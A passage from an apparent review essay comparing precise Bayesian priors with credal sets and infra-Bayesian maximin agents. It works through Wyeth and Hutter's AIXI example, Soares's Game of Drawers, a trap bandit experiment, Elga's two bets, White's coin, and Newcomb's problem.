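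The choice of reading can also change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 every turn. A dangerous action gives 2, but each use has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first turn has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. Always taking the dangerous action is worth only 2/3 if the end of the interaction is death, so the agent plays safe. On the ignorance reading, the agent assumes the worst about the missing turns, but no turn in this world can give less than 1. It therefore counts each missing turn as 1, which makes the dangerous action worth 4/3, and it takes that action.

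The two readings agree in the standard version of AIXI, where the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst possible continuation is an endless run of zero rewards. One can therefore describe AIXI, the best-known Bayesian agent, as a maximin agent without changing any of its choices. Wyeth and Hutter don't take this as an argument for maximin. They point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and that there may be a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead.

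### The Game of Drawers

In *Knightian uncertainty* (2014), Nate Soares, then a researcher at MIRI, argued against pessimism. The player in his Game of Drawers must open drawer A or drawer B of a box without knowing which of two boxes it is.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer A | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,300 (expected value $3) | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,500 (expected value $5) | $3 |
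| Drawer B | win $2 | win $10 | $2 |

If a player using maximin has Knightian uncertainty about which box it faces but trusts the odds inside, it picks drawer A and has a 99% chance of losing $1,000. A player with a precise prior who cares only about expected dollars picks B unless it is more than 5/6 sure that it faces Box 1. Soares concludes that maximin doesn't make an agent cautious, because the agent guards against one arbitrary part of its uncertainty and gambles freely on the rest.

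He thinks caution belongs in the utilities. He would rather have a sure $100 than a lottery that pays $101 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing him $898. The lottery has a slightly higher expected payoff, but the small risk of losing $898 matters more to him than the extra dollar. He is right, but maximin agents have utility functions too, and one that minds losing $1,000 as much as most people do will also choose drawer B. So the game shows only that maximin is no substitute for sensible utilities, not that it is a bad rule.

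Soares gives a more troubling example, in which a tennis match is over and an agent's credence that Anabel won could be anything from 0 to 1. A bookmaker offers odds of a billion to one on whichever competitor the agent chooses. An agent following maximin rejects a bet on Anabel, because she may have lost, and a bet on her opponent, because Anabel may have won. As with Ellsberg's urn, the agent can avoid this by tossing a coin to decide whom to back, but it seems odd that a rational agent should need a coin to accept such an offer.

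His other main objection is that maximin agents are "forced to play defensively forever", even if their environment is benign. A Bayesian can be just as defensive when facing an adversary and relax otherwise.

Infra-Bayesians reply that their agents have a prior over hypotheses and assume the worst only within each hypothesis. For example, an agent can learn a law that puts a low upper limit on the probability that someone will have a stroke in the next few seconds, and plan accordingly. It is pessimistic only about what no law in its hypothesis class describes.

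This works in the Game of Drawers. Suppose the agent gives weight w to the law "this is Box 2" and the rest to the law "this could be either box". Drawer A is then worth 3(1 − w) + 5w and drawer B is worth 2(1 − w) + 10w, so the agent prefers B when w is above 1/6. But a Bayesian who gives Box 2 a probability of w would make exactly the same choices. The infra-Bayesian avoids permanent pessimism by having a prior over laws, and somebody has to choose that prior too.

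### A bandit with a trap

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares simple infra-Bayesian agents, built for the study, with Bayesian ones. One of its tests illustrates Soares's complaint. The first of two arms pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets both probabilities every turn. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, and would do so even if the first kept paying more. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could be using the first arm as bait. They also acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would choose the second arm too.

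Their trap experiment lets the agents learn something. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a safe world that is all there is to it. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000 on each pull. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays better but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. These are the results for agents that always take the action they currently rate highest:

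| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior risk 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior risk 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior risk 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than the Bayesian agent that was wrongly confident of being safe, but no better than the one with an accurate prior. Thompson sampling hardly helped the overconfident Bayesian, whose median regret was still 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a typical regret of 39.6, which amounts to 99 pulls of the worse arm at 0.4 regret each.

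Aryal and colleagues tried only the two extreme priors, but we can estimate from their figures how a less extreme one would do. Each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the regret. Since the other arm earns 0.3 on average, the trapped arm must average −9.3, which is what it would earn with a 1% chance of losing 1,000 on each pull (0.7 − 10). A Bayesian who knows which arm pays better without the trap, and who assigns probability α to the trap being there, would value that arm at 0.7 − 10α. This is less than the other arm's 0.3 if α is above 4%.

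A Bayesian who initially gave catastrophe a 10% or 50% chance should therefore avoid the trap about as well as the infra-Bayesian agent did. The prior has to be somewhat above 4%, because the agent must first learn which arm gives the higher reward, and each harmless pull makes that arm look a little safer. This Bayesian should do about as badly as the infra-Bayesian agent in safe worlds, where it would avoid the better arm and never discover its mistake. The experiment is good evidence against giving catastrophe a 1% chance when it is nearly certain, but it doesn't show that an agent unsure about the risk needs a credal set.

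The two approaches could lead to different choices if the catastrophe were smaller. If the trap cost 50 instead of 1,000, the better-paying arm would be worth 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in a risky world, and the maximin agent would still avoid it. A Bayesian would avoid it only if it thought the risk was above 80%. When the stakes are this modest, the probability of danger matters a great deal, and a maximin agent that has no such probability can't take it into account.

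### Is a set less arbitrary than a number?

DiGiovanni granted that a credal set is somewhat arbitrary too, but thought it less arbitrary than a single distribution. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, sees no such advantage. She uses an example from Adam Elga in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any number for an onlooker's confidence that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, but so does choosing the range from 0.2 to 0.8 over the range from 0.2 to 0.80001.

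If a defender of sets says that several ranges are acceptable, a defender of numbers can say the same about numbers, and the argument against numbers fails. The defender of sets could instead use the full range from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chances are unknown. But people almost never know the exact chances of anything, so they would have the same uninformative opinion about nearly everything.

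DiGiovanni appealed to vagueness instead. Carr considers a version of this in which probabilities near the middle of the range get more weight than those near its edges. She asks what these weights could be, if not the agent's credences about which probabilities its evidence supports. If they are such credences, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian who is unsure what it ought to believe. She admits that her opponents may find another interpretation of the weights, so her argument doesn't prove that credal sets reduce to precise credences.

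Carr also answers Joyce's complaint about the exact 17/101 that a uniform prior produces for his coin. She replies that this number describes the agent's state of mind, and that the agent can doubt whether its evidence supports the number. A precise prior can also distinguish ignorance from knowledge. An agent that knows a coin is fair and an agent that treats every bias as equally likely both start with a credence of 1/2 in heads. After three heads in a row, the first agent's credence is still 1/2, while the second's has risen to 4/5.

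This answers the objection that having precise credences means claiming too much knowledge, but it doesn't help in choosing which credences to have. Carr accepts that limit. She holds that vague evidence calls for withholding judgment about which credences are rational, so naming them would undermine her view. That may be acceptable in philosophy, but anyone designing an ideal reasoner still has to specify a prior.

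### Accuracy

Other philosophers ask whether imprecise credences could bring an agent closer to the truth. Many of them, including Joyce, think that rules of rational belief are justified only if they serve accuracy. Schoenfield (2017) argues in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* that people who think this can't also require imprecise credences. Her example is a coin whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.95, where Joyce's view requires a credence that covers the whole range.

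Suppose i is an imprecise belief about whether a coin will land heads, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how accurate a belief turns out to be. If the coin lands heads, i gets some score r. A precise credence in heads would then score 0 if it were 0 and 1 if it were 1, and the score changes smoothly in between, so some precise credence p also scores r. If i scored higher than p on tails, it would be as accurate as p on heads and more accurate on tails, so p would never be worth having. If p scored higher on tails, i would never be worth having. Schoenfield assumes that neither can happen, because defenders of credal sets think that each of these beliefs is the right response to some body of evidence. So i and p must also score the same on tails, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer i to p.

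Schoenfield has a second proof, based on symmetry, for those who object to scoring an imprecise belief with a single number. The range from 0.05 to 0.95 is centred on 1/2, so it treats heads and tails alike and must be equally accurate either way, as must a precise credence of 1/2. If the range were more accurate than 1/2 when the coin landed heads, it would also be more accurate when the coin landed tails, and a credence of 1/2 would never be worth having. By the same reasoning, 1/2 is never more accurate than the range. But then accuracy couldn't require a credence of 1/2 even for a coin known to be fair, and nearly everyone thinks that credence is required. Schoenfield concludes that people who judge credences only by accuracy should not even permit imprecise credences like this one.

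Her proofs cover only a single yes-or-no question. *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, by Berger and Das, extends the argument to larger sets of possibilities. It shows that, under similar assumptions, every imprecise belief has an equally accurate precise counterpart, and many are certain to be less accurate than some precise belief.

Defenders of credal sets can reject the assumptions about how to measure accuracy. Carr's *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* finds that some measures favor imprecision, but only when combined with certain decision rules. Defenders can also deny that accuracy is all that matters, and hold that a belief should reflect how specific the evidence is even if this makes it no more accurate. Objections about accuracy matter less to infra-Bayesians, because they use credal sets to guarantee reward, and two equally accurate beliefs can lead to very different choices.

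The ties in accuracy would let an agent switch between a number and a range at will, without any new evidence, which is awkward for both sides. *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, by Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, develops a different account of accuracy to avoid this. On that account, an agent with an imprecise credence can sometimes rationally settle on an arbitrary number, but an agent with a precise credence can never rationally switch to a range without a reason.

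## Updating and sequences of decisions

Arguments about accuracy favor neither precise priors nor credal sets by much, so the comparison depends more on the choices each leads to. An agent usually makes many choices and learns things between them. With a credal set, it can make a series of choices that each look reasonable but are foolish together, and new information can make it abandon a good plan.

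### Elga's two bets

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes an agent that cares only about money and whose credence in a proposition H, such as rain tomorrow, ranges from 10% to 80%. Someone offers it two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent knows that both bets are coming and that its view of H won't change between them.

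Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both bets, because taking both gains $5 whatever happens. An agent with a precise credence in H never refuses both, because A is worth taking if that credence is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%.

A maximin agent that considers each bet by itself refuses both, because at 80%, A is worth 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 15 = −5 dollars, and at 10%, B is worth 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.50 dollars. But the agent knows that it will be offered both bets, so it can compare whole plans instead.

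| Plan | Expected value if H is 10% likely | Expected value if H is 80% likely | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Take only A | $12.50 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Take only B | −$7.50 | $10 | −$7.50 |
| Take neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Maximin picks the first plan. The agent can also reach that plan by backward induction, working out its last choice first. If it has taken A, taking B guarantees $5 and refusing B risks an expected loss of $5, so it will take B. If it has refused A, it will refuse B. Its first choice is therefore between both bets and neither, and it takes A.

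In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that a maximin agent takes at least one of the bets, whatever its range of probabilities for H. The proof assumes that the agent is sure it will still follow maximin later, remember its first choice and keep the same view of H. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that his argument does not work against maximin.

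Maximality, the rule that DiGiovanni's clueless reasoner uses, excludes taking neither bet when applied to whole plans, since taking both is better under every distribution. But when applied one step at a time, it still permits refusing each bet in turn. Suppose the agent expects to decide on bet B by tossing a coin, whatever it does about A. If H is 80% likely, taking A is worth half of $5 plus half of −$5, or $0, while refusing A is worth half of $10, or $5. So the agent may refuse A. Bet B alone is then worth anything from −$7.50 to $10, so the agent may refuse that too. Chandler proves that Levi's rule, E-admissibility, has the same problem. Levi knew this and accepted it, because he saw no obligation to judge both bets by the same distribution.

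### Attempts at a repair

Elga considers several rules that would require an agent to accept at least one of the two bets. Under one, the agent acts on the midpoint of its range, here 45%. It would then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and it is hard to see why evidence too vague for an exact probability should support an exact price. Maximin has a similar problem that Elga doesn't mention. It gives the agent two exact prices, since the agent will pay at most $10 for the ticket and sell it for no less than $80. This should trouble anyone who adopts credal sets because exact numbers seem unjustified, rather than for the guarantees.

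Another proposal is that acting narrows the agent's range of probabilities, so that refusing A commits it to thinking H at least 60% likely. Elga replies that, if this were right, someone unsure whether it will rain would become confident that it will by putting on a poncho.

The most promising repair is for the agent to make a plan and keep to it. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Suppose she is considering B after refusing A, and compare this with a case in which B is the only bet she ever hears about. Her beliefs about H and the money she stands to win or lose are the same in both cases, so Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take B in one and leave it optional in the other. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans makes no more sense than a rule against breaking mirrors. This objection assumes that a choice should depend only on what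 the agent can still affect. Defenders of resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, reject that assumption, and an agent that settles on a whole policy in advance doesn't need it.

Sarah Moss has a different reply, which *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) develops further. She thinks an agent with an imprecise credence must identify with some precise credence in its range whenever it acts, but may identify with a different one later. In her example, someone is deciding whether their elderly mother should move in with them or with a sister in a distant city. They lean toward having her at home, where she would use the bus, so they refuse to trade five bus tickets for 5,000 air miles. The next morning, without any new evidence, they lean toward the sister and refuse to trade 5,000 air miles for six bus tickets. Making both trades would have gained them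 a ticket, but Moss thinks they have simply changed their mind, as rational people sometimes do.

Moss adds that people usually can't change their minds as quickly and effortlessly as Elga's case requires, so refusing both of his bets would normally be irrational. This conclusion depends on human psychology. A machine might be able to switch credences instantly, and then Moss's rule wouldn't stop it from refusing both bets.

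In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's conditions on rational sequences of choices are too strong. According to Lennertz, they show that similar problems arise for agents whose credences are precise but whose values are not. Someone who knew exactly where the mother would live, but couldn't rank bus tickets against air miles, might refuse the same two trades. Few people would conclude from this that a rational agent needs an exact exchange rate between every pair of goods.

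Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects to the backward induction because people with imprecise credences tend to bet on a whim, much as they would if asked whether a jar of sweets held at least 150. If they can't predict what they will do about B, they can't reason backward from it. Mahtani thinks this unsteadiness is typical of the cases that made imprecise credences attractive, so a rule that removes it misdescribes those cases. She also objects to Elga's solution, which makes nearly everyone irrational. Her argument about unsteady betting works well against maximin as an account of ordinary people, but an ideal reasoner that always follows maximin can predict its own bets, except where two options tie. One that follows maximality often can't, because the rule doesn't settle what it will do.

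A forum discussion in July 2026 produced a way for such an agent to avoid the bad outcome anyway. In the post *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Grilo (2026) recommended Elga's paper of the same title and endorsed its conclusion. Michael St Jules replied that the agent should take A at the start, because this rules out ending up with neither bet. Taking A is either better than refusing it or incomparable with refusing it, depending on what the agent would later do about B, and St Jules would ignore the incomparable cases. Grilo objected that imprecise credences were supposed to leave A optional. St Jules answered that they do so only when A is offered by itself.

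This works, but it adds a new principle to maximality. Ordinary maximality lets an agent that expects to toss a coin over B refuse A, because refusing is better on one of the agent's distributions. The new principle seems reasonable here, but a defender of maximality would need to show that it doesn't cause problems in other cases.

### White's coin

In Elga's case the agent learns nothing between its choices. When an agent with imprecise credences learns something, its credence in a proposition may dilate, or spread over a wider range. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman gave the first detailed mathematical treatment of dilation in 1993, and Roger White later used it as an objection to imprecise credences.

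In White's example, you have no idea whether some proposition p is true, but White knows. He paints over both faces of a fair coin and writes "p" on one and "not p" on the other. He tells you the true statement is on the heads side. He tosses the coin and you see "p" facing up. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true. If you had seen "not p", you would know that it landed heads if and only if p is false.

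Let H be the proposition that the coin landed heads, and let the credence in p range from 0.1 to 0.9. Before the toss, every distribution in the set gives H a probability of 1/2 and treats it as independent of p. If a distribution gives p a probability of q, its probability for H becomes q when "p" comes up, since H and p then match, and 1 − q when H and p differ. Either way, the credence in H widens from exactly 0.5 to the range 0.1 to 0.9.

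White finds this absurd, since you know beforehand that it will happen, and the coin is still fair. James Joyce defends it as correct learning. Once you know that H and p match, you must have the same credence in both, and a match is no evidence about p. So if your credence in p was right, your credence in H has to widen to the same range. The two results also leave you in different states, even though the range for H is the same after either one. A distribution that gives H a probability of 0.9 after a match gives it 0.1 after a mismatch. Since the two results are equally likely, each distribution's expected future probability for H is still 1/2.

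This is a good defence of the beliefs, but the choices they lead to are harder to defend. Suppose a bet on H wins 1.2 or loses 1. Before the toss, it is worth 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 under every distribution, so a maximin agent plans to take it. After either result, the bet's lower expectation is 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.78, so the agent abandons its plan and refuses. In a long series of such bets, each with a new coin and a new proposition, it would refuse every one, even though always accepting would earn about 0.1 a round.

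An agent that foresees this should pay up to 0.1 to avoid seeing the coin. Elga mentions this aversion to information as a remaining problem for maximin. An agent with a precise prior has no such reason to avoid free information. If its credence in p is 0.7, for instance, it will take the bet after a match, when the bet is worth 0.54, and refuse it after a mismatch, so seeing the coin raises the value of its plan from 0.1 to 0.27.

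### The infra-Bayesian update

Kosoy and Appel avoid dilation's effect on choices by changing the update rule. The usual rule updates each distribution by discarding the branch that didn't happen and scaling up the rest. The infra-Bayesian rule also removes the unobserved branch from the distribution, but it first works out what the agent's plan would have earned there and keeps that amount as an offset. As Aryal and colleagues set it out, each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a payoff function f at

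λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

Suppose the agent planned to take the bet on H whatever it saw, and it sees a match. The distributions at the two ends of the range then give these scores:

| Probability of p | Bet's value in the observed branch | Offset from the unobserved branch | Score for accepting | Score for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.39 | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | −0.39 | 0.1 | −0.39 |

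The branch values are half the usual conditional ones because each branch has a probability of 1/2. Accepting scores 0.1 in the worst case and refusing scores −0.39, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final step rescales the scores so that a sure payoff of 0 scores 0 and a sure payoff of 1 scores 1. Accepting then scores 0.98 and refusing scores 0, so their order is unchanged.

A Bayesian can ignore the unobserved branch because, with one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option. With a set, the offset differs between distributions, so it can change which one is the worst case. A distribution that makes the bet look bad after a match also makes it look good after a mismatch, and ordinary updating discards this connection.

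If the set has only one member, the new rule gives the same results as Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four simple bandit problems, and their infra-Bayesian agent made the same choices as a Bayesian one throughout. They also point out that the update creates no new corners in the set, so a program only has to track the corners it started with. White's example has two corners, which are shown in the table.

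A drawback is that the same agent with the same evidence can take or refuse the same bet depending on what it would have been offered if the coin had landed the other way, even though it knows the coin did not. Suppose nobody would have offered the bet after a mismatch. The offset is then zero, accepting after a match scores −0.39, refusing scores 0, and the agent refuses. Elga's objection about Sally applies here too, and the agent also has to remember or work out what its plan would have earned in every branch that is no longer possible.

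### What the economists gave up

Economists had already argued over this trade-off. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who explained the choices in Ellsberg's urn as ordinary suspicion, also objected that models of ambiguity aversion lead to odd behaviour over time, such as avoiding free information. Marciano Siniscalchi replied that an agent can't in general combine preferences like those in Ellsberg's urn with both dynamic consistency and indifference to branches that didn't happen, which economists call consequentialism. He was willing to give up dynamic consistency. His agent foresees that it will change its mind and plans for that, so it might well pay not to see White's coin.

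Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider kept dynamic consistency by restricting which credal sets an agent may have. Their condition, rectangularity, requires that if the set allows some probabilities after one observation and some after another, it also allows every combination of them. For White's coin, the set would have to include a distribution on which H has a probability of 0.1 after a match and 0.1 after a mismatch, so the coin isn't fair on that distribution. The agent would refuse the bet from the start and never change its mind, but only because it had given up its knowledge that the coin is fair. That seems too much to give up here, although the condition may do little harm when the agent has no such knowledge.

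Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff gave up consequentialism instead. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its distributions, chosen according to its original plan and the options it had. After a match in White's example, the agent could drop every distribution that gives p a probability below 5/11, or about 0.45. The bet's lower expectation would then be 0, so the agent could take it as planned. The infra-Bayesian rule also gives up consequentialism, but it keeps all the distributions and uses offsets instead.

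An agent with a precise prior has both dynamic consistency and consequentialism in all these examples, but it gives up the preference pattern in Ellsberg's urn. Having both is an advantage of precise priors, at least for anyone who doesn't think ideal agents should have Ellsberg's preferences.

### Newcomb's problem

Ignoring the branches that didn't happen is less attractive when other agents can predict the reasoner's choices. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box. Taking both always adds the contents of the transparent box, but players who do this tend to find the opaque box empty.

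Aryal and colleagues always put $1 in the transparent box, and they put $10 in the opaque box only if the predictor expects one-boxing. If the predictor is right with probability α, one-boxing earns 10α on average and taking both boxes earns 11(1 − α) + α = 11 − 10α. One-boxing is better if α is above 0.55. Their infra-Bayesian agent chose the better policy both above and below that threshold.

Agents that learn the value of each action separately can do worse here. Suppose an accurate predictor reads the agent's policy but can't foresee which action a randomizing agent will take on a given round. An agent that nearly always one-boxes will find that it earns an extra dollar whenever it takes both boxes. It will then take both more often, and the predictor will respond by leaving the opaque box empty. James Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that value-learning agents can't settle on a policy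 that is unstable in this way. An agent that compares whole policies counts the predictor's response as part of each policy's value.

But credal sets play no part in this result. The programmers told the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty. Each policy gave only one distribution over outcomes, so the policy's lower expectation was its expected value. A Bayesian that also chose between policies would have made the same choices. The experiment therefore supports choosing by policy, but it doesn't test whether an agent should have a credal set.
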